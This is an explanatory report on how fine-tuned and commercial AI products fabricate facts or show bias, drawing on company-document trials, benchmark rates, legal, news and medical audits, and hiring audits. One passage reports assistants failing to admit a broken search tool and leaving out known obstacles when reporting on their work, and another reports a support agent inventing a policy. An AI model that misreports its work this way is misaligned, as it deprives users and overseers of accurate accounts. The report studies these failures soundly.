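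### Plain text or questions and answers

A company's documents aren't usually written as questions and answers, so training directly on their text saves the work of converting them. Shi and colleagues compared training on fixed-length stretches of document text with training on question-and-answer pairs.

| Training data | Acceptable | Fully correct | Contains unsupported facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
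| None | 52.8% | 28% | 65.9% |
| Fixed-length text | 52.3% | 15% | 57.1% |
| Questions and answers | 83.5% | 54% | 29.6% |

The model trained on plain text gave no more acceptable answers than the untrained model, and only about half as many fully correct ones. The question-and-answer run used an estimated 28% more computation, which seems unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points. But the test consisted of questions, so the model trained on questions and answers had an advantage in format as well as in knowledge.

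*From Style to Facts* (2025) compared training Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions and answers with training it on Wikipedia-style articles. Questions and answers gave better results even when the test was to fill in a blank or complete a Wikipedia article, so a match in format between training and test doesn't seem to fully explain their advantage. Their results were generally strong except on reasoning tasks.

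In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral assistant with 7 billion weights on documents about 24 invented businesses, so the answers couldn't have been in its earlier training data. The model answered 6.8% of questions correctly before this training and 13.6% after training on the plain text.

The wrong answers show how a half-learned fact can turn into a fabrication. In the documents, Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher, founded DoodleDreamDelight Publishing. The trained model named the founder as Emily Carter, a former graphic designer. It also replaced Maxine "Max" Marlowe, a circus performer who founded a scooter company, with two founders, Maxine Chen and Nathaniel Thompson, who had previously worked at Tesla and Google. In both cases, the model seems to have kept a first name and filled in the rest with more typical details. Partly right answers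 like these may be harder to catch than completely wrong ones.

Pulivarthi and colleagues think the problem is that specialist documents rarely repeat a fact in different words. When a model reads the same sentence on every pass through the data, it can learn to continue that exact wording without learning the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. To address this, they replace some of the input tokens on each pass, usually between 10% and 30%, while still training the model to predict the original next token. Because the input changes each time, memorising the exact wording helps less.

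| Training on the invented companies | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Plain text | 13.6% |
| Plain text with masked tokens | 26.8% |
| Nearly five times as much text, from paraphrases | 27.4% |
| Ten times as much text, from descriptions of how names in the text are related | 36.1% |
| Those descriptions, with altered tokens | 53.1% |

Altering the tokens worked about as well as paraphrasing and took less than a sixth of the computation. But even with the best combination, nearly half the answers were wrong or missing. The benefit was much smaller in a newer Qwen model with 14 billion weights, where masking raised accuracy on the invented companies from 9.1% to 12.9%. The researchers didn't train any model on questions and answers, so their results can't be ranked against Wnuan's.

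Training on plain documents can still be useful as a first stage. In Kou and colleagues' experiments, training a model to reconstruct the documents before training it on questions improved its answers by 0.4 to 7.7 points in all eight combinations of model and document collection. The heating company could train the model on its manuals first, then write several differently worded questions about each fault code for the second stage, including some that give the meaning and ask for the code.

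### Names that can't be guessed

A model can do well on questions similar to those it was trained on without learning the new terms they use. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant on 1,260 question-and-answer pairs about the products of Lamini, a software firm. The test questions were very similar to the training questions. About 82% of the model's test answers were right, though nearly half of those included details that weren't in the reference answers.

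The researchers then tested the model on the names of 39 functions and settings in Lamini's software. They judged that 23 of the names, such as "cancel_job", gave away what the function or setting does, and the other 16 did not. The model had to describe each function or setting, then name it from a description, and finally pick its name from a list of similar ones. A name went on to the next test only if the model passed the previous one.

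| Type of name | Tested | Described correctly | Named from a description | Picked from similar names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Can be guessed | 23 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Can't be guessed | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The model seems to have worked out many of the descriptions from the names themselves. That would fail on a boiler's fault codes, because nothing in a code such as "F28" indicates its meaning. The later results rest on very few cases. The zero for naming the less obvious functions, for example, comes from only three attempts. Porwal and colleagues also report no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so their study can't show how much the training helped or harmed. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model with more training data might do much better.

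### Models fine-tuned on scientific papers

Specialist models are another way to test whether training on a subject makes a model more reliable about it. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared seven models fine-tuned on scientific text with the general models they came from. Every model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific topics, then listed references to support it.

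The researchers split the paragraphs into separate claims and checked most of these claims against a survey article on the topic. They also scored how assertive the wording was, from 1 to 6, and whether the references existed. The table gives each score before and after scientific fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Specialist model | Support from survey | Assertiveness | References |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
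| Tulu 2 7B | SciTulu | 0.627 → 0.632 | 4.77 → 4.82 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| Tulu 2 70B | SciTulu | 0.656 → 0.655 | 4.79 → 4.80 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenScholar | 0.650 → 0.628 | 4.79 → 4.79 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciLitLLM | 0.652 → 0.598 | 4.78 → 4.75 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SciLitLLM | 0.667 → 0.604 | 4.81 → 4.79 | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | S1-Base | 0.671 → 0.605 | 4.85 → 4.91 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
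| Qwen3 32B | S1-Base | 0.660 → 0.608 | 4.83 → 4.85 | 0.37 → 0.23 |

As a group, the specialist models scored worse than their starting models on factual support and references, and their wording was more assertive. Factual support fell in five pairs but barely changed in the two Tulu pairs. In a further check of three pairs against web pages, OpenScholar did better than its starting model, while the other two specialists did worse.

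Only two of the seven pairs, the smaller SciTulu and the smaller S1-Base, show the pattern Abu Ahmad and colleagues describe, in which the specialist model is less confident internally but more assertive in its wording. The researchers measured internal confidence by the probabilities each model gave to the words it wrote. All four specialists with 8 billion weights or fewer became less confident, while all three larger ones became more confident. The changes in assertiveness are at most 0.06 points on the six-point scale, which a reader would be unlikely to notice.

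The reference scores fell in every pair, but the scoring penalises short lists as well as invented entries. If a model lists *n* references and *v* of them exist, the score combines precision, *v*/*n*, with coverage, which is *v*/5 up to a maximum of 1:

score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

A model that lists two references, both real, has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.4, so it scores 0.57 even though it invented nothing. The larger SciTulu listed 2.1 references on average, compared with 5.1 for its starting model, so some of its decline probably comes from shorter lists. Most of the other specialists averaged more than five, so short lists explain less of their decline.

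The measure of factual support is also weak. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people who judged a sample of the claims agreed with the survey-based check at only 0.05 and with the web-based check at 0.27. Two people judging the same claims reached only 0.30. A true claim may not appear in the survey article, and people often disagreed about what counted as a scientific fact.

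The study therefore suggests that scientific fine-tuning failed to make these models more reliable, but its evidence that fine-tuning made them much worse is weaker. It also can't isolate the effect of the scientific text, because the developers used different training methods and mixed in different general data. Forgetting caused by new facts could explain some of the decline, but the study didn't test for it.

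### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

The Beijing project also tested retrieval, using an index of about 600,000 passages from company files. For each question, the software added the five best-matching passages to the prompt. The change in the last two columns depends on whether any of the five came from the same business area as the question.

| Model | Acceptable without retrieval | Acceptable with retrieval | Change, some from the right area | Change, none from the right area |
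|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before company training | 52.8% | 73.0% | +35.8 | −4.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.1% | 76.2% | +6.5 | −20.1 |
| After reward training | 91.5% | 81.8% | −2.5 | −21.2 |

Retrieval helped the untrained model a lot but made the final model worse. A likely reason is that the trained models could already answer many of the questions correctly, and irrelevant passages led them to wrong answers. Their training had never included retrieved passages, so it hadn't taught them to ignore irrelevant ones. For 274 of the 707 questions, the search found nothing from the right area of the business, which suggests the search was poor.

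These figures therefore don't show that fine-tuning is better than retrieval in general. A better search might have closed much of the gap between 73.0% and 91.5%. Shi and colleagues suggest adding passages to the prompt only when the search rates them as very likely to be relevant. They also caution that passages from the right area may not contain the answer, and that the questions the search failed on may have been harder.

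In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods on questions that require a model to combine two or more facts. The facts came from Wikipedia accounts of 2024 events, which happened after the models' training data ended. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Starting model | No new information | Training on plain text | Retrieval | Training on questions |
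|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, base | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, assistant | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The methods ranked in the same order for all three models, two of which were base models in the strict sense. But the design favoured training on questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same short passages, so a model may have trained on a question very similar to one in the test. The fine-tuned models also learned to choose among options, while the models that used retrieval had only three worked examples.

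Training on plain text may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. Yang and colleagues split the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens, but their general settings cut off training sequences after 300 tokens. If that limit applied to the plain text, most of each chunk was left out of training.

In both the Beijing trial and the Wikipedia comparison, training on questions worked best when the test questions resembled the training ones. The heating company can't rely on that resemblance, because customers will describe faults in ways it won't foresee. It also sometimes changes its prices and warranty terms. With retrieval, it can replace the old page, but a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old price until the company retrains it.

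### Checking what retrieval returns

Models that search for documents before answering can invent plausible links to documents that the search never returned. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant sometimes did this when the financial data company Bloomberg gave it to 55 of its staff for a month. In tests on about 500 of the staff's questions, 31% of the answers from an 8-billion-weight model and 18% of those from a 70-billion-weight model contained at least one invented link. Telling the models to cite a source after every sentence raised the figures to 54% and 23%.

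The team eliminated these links with a check that does not change the model's weights. The model first copies passages from the retrieved documents. A program then calculates what share of each passage's five-word sequences also appear in the document it cites. A passage of 24 words has 20 such sequences, so if 15 of them appear in the document, the overlap is 0.75. The program keeps passages above 0.7 and trims the others to the part that matches. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents for the source, and it drops the passage if it finds none. The model then writes its answer from what remains.

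With this check, the share of answers that cited at least one document chosen by an expert rose from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger one. A company can therefore prevent a particular kind of fabrication without removing the model's tendency to produce it. The check doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a genuine passage may be out of date or the model may misread it. The heating company's assistant could also quote accurately from the manual for a different boiler.

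### What company records could do to bias

None of these trials measured social bias. The Beijing group's training data came from policies, standards and procedures, and its tests covered factual questions, general knowledge and instruction following. Shi and colleagues say that Wnuan isn't meant to make automated personnel decisions or other decisions with serious consequences. A company that instead trains a model on records of how its staff treated people risks teaching it any unfair decisions in those records. Starting with a fair model wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because Steed and colleagues' classifiers learned gender gaps from biographies even when they started from random weights.

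How the company trains and runs the model affects how much of an unfair pattern reaches customers. Suppose staff offered a same-week appointment to 60% of customers in one neighbourhood and 40% of customers in the same circumstances in another. If the software samples its decisions, the fine-tuned assistant will roughly repeat the 20-percentage-point gap, as a base model does with a skew in pronouns. If the software always takes the more likely decision, everyone in the first neighbourhood gets the early appointment and nobody in the second does. With rates of 90% and 70%, the same rule would offer everyone an early appointment and the gap would disappear.

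Reward training could widen the gap even if the software samples its decisions. Suppose the model earns 1 point whenever its decision matches the recorded one, and offers early appointments in the second neighbourhood with probability *q*. Its expected reward there is

0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 − 0.2*q*,

which is highest when *q* is zero. In the first neighbourhood the same calculation gives 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model would soften this effect but wouldn't reverse its direction. The Beijing project gave 60% of its reward for agreement with a reference answer. That makes sense for a pressure limit in a technical standard, but with past decisions as the reference answers, it would reward the model for copying the staff's habits.

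The heating company could find out where a bias came from by comparing three models: the original assistant, a version fine-tuned only on manuals, and a version fine-tuned on the same manuals plus appointment records. It would send each model requests that differ only in the customer's name or postcode. A difference in the answers from all three would suggest that the bias came from the original assistant, while a difference only in the third would suggest that it came from the records. If the difference first appeared in the version trained on manuals, the fine-tuning may have weakened the developer's fairness training. The company should train each fine-tuned version several times with different random seeds.

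## Fabricated answers in products on the market

The trials on company documents used models that the researchers could retrain. Outsiders can't retrain a product on sale, so they test it by asking questions and checking the answers. Developers and independent firms run similar tests on the assistant models that companies build on.

### How often current assistants fabricate

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. At its launch in 2025 it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining costs nothing. The firm also publishes a separate hallucination rate:

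hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals).

This rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rates for OpenAI's two newest models. The other figures below come from *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), which gives the same rates for OpenAI's two models.

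| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all questions. If it got 60 questions in 100 right, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline or partly answer 16. A model with the same accuracy and Carbon's rate would give only about 4 wrong answers. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra on this test, but Astra guesses far more often than the Gemini models on questions it can't answer correctly.

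All these models started as base models, yet their rates range from 8% to 59%. Post-training probably explains much of that spread, because it can teach an assistant when to decline to answer, although the base models differ too.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a lower figure for Carbon on the same benchmark. The two reports may have divided by different totals. If Carbon got 62% of the questions right, wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 38% would be 4.2% of all questions. One of the reports may also be mistaken. Few customers were using Carbon at first. Google had offered it only to selected users when it took first place on AA-Omniscience in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

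Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI counted how many of Astra's responses contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

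Choosing questions this way can also make a new model look more reliable than an older one when it isn't. Suppose two models each always fail the same 5% of questions, picked at random and separately for each model. On a test made entirely from the older model's errors, the older model would fail every question and the newer one about 5%. Real models don't repeat their errors so consistently, and OpenAI drew on more than one earlier model, so the effect on its test should be much smaller.

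In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the company changed this to 2% within hours and later changed it back. OpenAI said that it had made fixes to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, which affects how precise the measured rate is. A measured rate of 4.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4% to 6% if the test had 500 items, or about 3.6% to 4.8% if it had 5,000.

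Newer models don't always fabricate less. In one of OpenAI's tests, the assistant gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. It fails if it doesn't admit this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. But when OpenAI ran a test of this kind on GPT-6.2 Astra through its programming interface, the failure rate rose from 7.58% to 23.00%, 极客公园 reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. The heating company should test what its assistant tells customers when the index of manuals is offline.

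Making an assistant decline fewer questions can increase its wrong answers as well as its right ones. On closed-book questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more of both. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower.

### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

A single set of results can produce several hallucination rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, includes a multilingual test of facts. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure about 55.2%. If it got the remaining 32.7% right, all of these rates describe its performance:

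| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
|---|---:|
| All questions | 12.1% |
| Questions it didn't get right | 18.0% |
| Questions it tried to answer | 27.0% |

AA-Omniscience's formula gives 18.0%. A customer who wants to know how far to trust an answer on the screen needs the 27.0%.

The reported error rate also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible, since if each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven claims has about a 5.5% chance of containing an error. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites *Mashable*, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for the same model and adds that the rate fell when the model could browse the web.

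The difficulty of the questions affects the rate too. AA-Omniscience tests recall of specialised facts, which most customers don't ask for. The heating company can't use the 8% or the 59% to predict the rate on its own website. It would have to put its customers' questions to each candidate model, with the same manuals in the prompt, and score all the answers by the same rule.

### Legal research tools

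*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the most careful audit of products sold as reliable, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters tools, all used for American legal research. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". All three tools retrieved text from their vendors' own legal databases, but the vendors disclosed much less about any fine-tuning.

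The researchers wrote 202 questions and published their plan before scoring the answers. Some questions asked about general doctrine or about the law in a particular place or time. Others asked for simple facts about a case or contained a false premise. An answer counted as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that didn't support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for a correct statement. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without retrieval on the same questions, as it was a leading general model at the time.

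| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 43% |

The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but far more often than their advertising implied. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate largely because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. When incomplete answers are excluded, nearly half of its answers were hallucinated, about the same share as for Westlaw's tool and GPT-4, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote longer answers than the other two legal tools, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

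Retrieval failed in more than one way. Lexis+ AI presented a constitutional test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. Old judgments that apply the test are still in any legal database, so an accurate reading of a retrieved case could lead to this error. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that isn't in them, which looks more like invention by the model. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for the notable opinions of a judge who doesn't exist, it answered with a real case that had the judge's first name in its title.

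These tools have since changed, and general assistants have caught up with some specialist ones. In the October 2025 *Vals Legal AI Report*, the testing firm Vals AI compared three other legal products with ChatGPT and practising lawyers on about 200 research questions. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT could search the web, so the small gap between it and the specialist products is weak evidence of how well the underlying models would answer without documents.

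Retrieval performed better in an experiment with users. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students realistic legal tasks in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The students worked with Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained roughly as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced more. The students could correct a tool's errors before submitting their work, so these results reflect both the tool's reliability and the user's care.

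### News answers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, plus some of their own. They asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible, then scored more than 3,000 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context and handling of opinion.

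They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. A missing or misleading source was enough to count, so this isn't a fabrication rate. Sourcing problems appeared in 31% of responses, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. The audit is more than a year old and tested a consumer product with search, so it doesn't contradict the low rates for Gemini 4 on AA-Omniscience.

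All four assistants could search the web, but some responses in late May and June 2025 still named Francis, who had died in April, as the current pope. The model may have answered from pretraining text that predated his death, or the search may have returned an old article, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording of the answer.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier on its own reporting. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of responses in that test and 37% in the later audit. The drop is encouraging, but a change in the questions, the models or the search software could have caused it.

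Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of Columbia University's Tow Center, set a narrower task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave eight AI search products passages from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity, the most accurate, was wrong 37% of the time. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses.

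The right page was easy to find, so a gap in the pretraining text doesn't excuse these errors. But models are bad at storing arbitrary details such as web addresses, and a product that writes an address from memory when its search fails will often invent one. Bloomberg's overlap check would catch a false quotation. A company could catch an invented address even more simply, by having a program reject every link that the search didn't return.

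### Medical transcripts and notes

Tools that write up medical appointments usually use two models, either of which can fabricate content. A speech model turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examines made-up text in transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech model. Whisper writes a transcript token by token, much as a language model does, with the sound as its prompt. The researchers ran it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those fabrications could cause harm, for instance by adding violence or false personal details. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed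 a number of people.

Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses, which are frequent in aphasia. When there is little sound to constrain the next word, the model seems to rely on what usually follows in text. Several competing speech services invented nothing comparable on the recordings Whisper got wrong, so the fault is avoidable in automatic transcription.

Those tests date from 2023 and used no medical product. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language to build a transcription tool for clinicians. The fine-tuning may have lowered, raised or not changed how often Whisper invented text. Nabla's tool deleted the recording afterwards, so a clinician who doubted a sentence could not check it against the audio.

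In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied the second step. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 450 consultations, using different prompts and procedures but no fine-tuning. Doctors then checked 12,999 sentences in the notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of what the transcripts contained.

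The average note had about 29 sentences, so at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes (1 − 0.9853²⁹) would contain at least one hallucination if hallucinations occurred at random. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations. Some prompts worked much better than others. With the same model, one change to the procedure could raise the number of serious errors or remove most of them. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells a note-writing tool, so they had an interest in showing that careful design makes such tools safe.

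### Air Canada and other incidents

The best-known legal case about a company chatbot may not have involved a language model. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. A page linked in the same reply gave the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

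In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

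Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, when most customer-service chatbots chose from answers that staff had written in advance. The false statement could therefore have come from an outdated script. The case makes the heating company answerable for a wrong warranty term whatever caused it, but it is poor evidence that products inherit hallucinations.

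An incident at the software company Cursor more likely involved a language model. In April 2025, a fault was logging some users out when they switched between devices. When one user asked about it, the company's automated support agent replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Some customers cancelled before Cursor apologised and explained that an AI had written the reply. Cursor hadn't published the agent's instructions or the documents behind it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent had misread something or made the policy up.

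### Counting invented court citations

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many documents that cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps the best-known record, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 cases in American courts, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions over 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

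These counts prove that the people who sign documents often miss invented citations. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many errors they caught before filing, or how many errors went unnoticed. The counts also include each document only once, even if it has 15 invented cases.

The growth is also hard to interpret. The total rose about eightfold in a year, but it is cumulative, so it would have risen even if courts had found new cases at a steady pace. If four times as many filings used AI, and judges and opponents caught twice the share of errors, the number of new cases would rise eightfold without any change in the models. The count could also rise as models became more reliable, because lawyers who rarely see a model fail may stop checking its output.

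### Where a product's error comes from

One of these court cases shows how hard it is to trace an error to a particular product. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers filed a brief in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. A lawyer had prepared the outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, and no one could tell from the brief itself which product had invented the cases. Colleagues at a second firm put the material into the brief without checking it. The lawyers' failure to check was enough for the court-appointed official to impose $31,100 in costs.

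A false answer from a single product can have several causes. Suppose the heating company's assistant tells a customer that a fault code means low pressure when it actually means a blocked flue. The base model may have learned too little about the code, and post-training may have taught the assistant to guess anyway. The company's fine-tuning could have disturbed what the model knew about an older boiler. The search may have returned the wrong manual, the manual itself may be wrong, or the customer may have mistyped the code.

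A vendor could narrow down the possible causes of a fabricated answer by disclosing which model and version it started from, what it trained the model on, and which documents the software retrieved for the answer. Few vendors publish all of this. Vendors also replace the underlying model from time to time, so an auditor who tests the same product in March and June may be testing two different models.

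Some products show their sources, which helps a little in tracing a false answer. The error came from the cited page if the false statement appears there, but if the page contains the right answer, the model misread it. When the page is irrelevant, the user can't tell whether the search missed the right page or there was none to find.

### Testing a product against its starting model

The most direct way to find out whether a product inherited its errors is to put the same questions to the product and to the model it started from. As a made-up example, suppose an auditor asks both 200 questions:

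| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model right | 130 | 10 |
| Starting model wrong | 40 | 20 |

The starting model is wrong 60 times and the product 30 times, so adaptation halved the error rate. It corrected 40 errors and introduced 10 new ones, which the overall rates alone do not show.

The product may have inherited the 20 shared errors from its base model. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, chance would produce about 30 × 60/200 = 9 shared ones. But some questions are hard for every model, which also produces overlap. The auditor should therefore ask an unrelated model the same questions. If that model also makes 60 errors and shares 18 of the product's 30, the difficulty of the questions explains nearly all the overlap. The wording of the errors is also evidence, because two models that invent the same case name are more likely to share a source than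 two that give different wrong answers.

A third version, the starting model with the product's retrieved documents in its prompt, would help separate the effects of retrieval and fine-tuning. The auditor would also need the base model in the strict sense to trace an error back to pretraining, but the developers of most commercial assistants don't release it. An assistant can give a different answer each time, so the auditor should ask every question several times.

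Of the audits described here, the legal one by Magesh and colleagues came closest to comparing products with their underlying models. They put the same questions to the products and to GPT-4, which hallucinated more often than any of them. But GPT-4 may not have been the exact model inside any of the products, and it didn't have the vendors' documents. The comparison suggests that products built with retrieval fabricate less than a general model without it, but it can't show how many of the remaining errors came from the underlying model. The Beijing trial of Wnuan did include the before-and-after test, but Wnuan's own developers carried it out.

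The heating company is in a better position than an outside auditor because it has access to both its finished assistant and the model it started from. It could begin with a few hundred real customer questions whose answers its engineers have checked, plus some about fault codes that don't exist. It should save the retrieved pages with every answer so that its engineers can tell whether an error came from a failed search or a misread manual.

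## Biased decisions in products on the market

A customer who gets the wrong meaning for a fault code can check the manual, but an applicant rejected by screening software usually can't tell whether the same application would have succeeded under another name. Auditors can find out by submitting the same application under two different names.

The hiring and care audits described here all tested language models in simulated uses, with prompts that the researchers wrote. None tested a product that an employer or hospital had bought, so they measure only the bias a model could bring to such a product.

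### How a paired-résumé audit works

Economists developed the method to test human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Employers called back applicants with distinctively White names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap in callback rates of about 2 percentage points.

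Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put language models in the employer's place. They made four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only the pairs with different answers affect the result:

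gap = (pairs where only the White-named applicant got a yes − pairs where only the Black-named applicant did) / all pairs.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the two counts were 953 and 443 out of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The name made no difference in the other 94% of pairs. Unlike a gap between real White and Black applicants, this gap can't reflect differences in qualifications.

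### Which group the models favour

Newer models gave different results. The table shows five of the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
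| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names. The largest race gap was 3.0 points in favour of Black names, in Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest gender gap was 5.8 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed a bias from pretraining and later reduced the reversal. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and no base models.

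In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models released in 2025 or later. Each model chose between two applicants for the same job. The researchers varied the name and graduation year of one applicant to signal race, gender and age.

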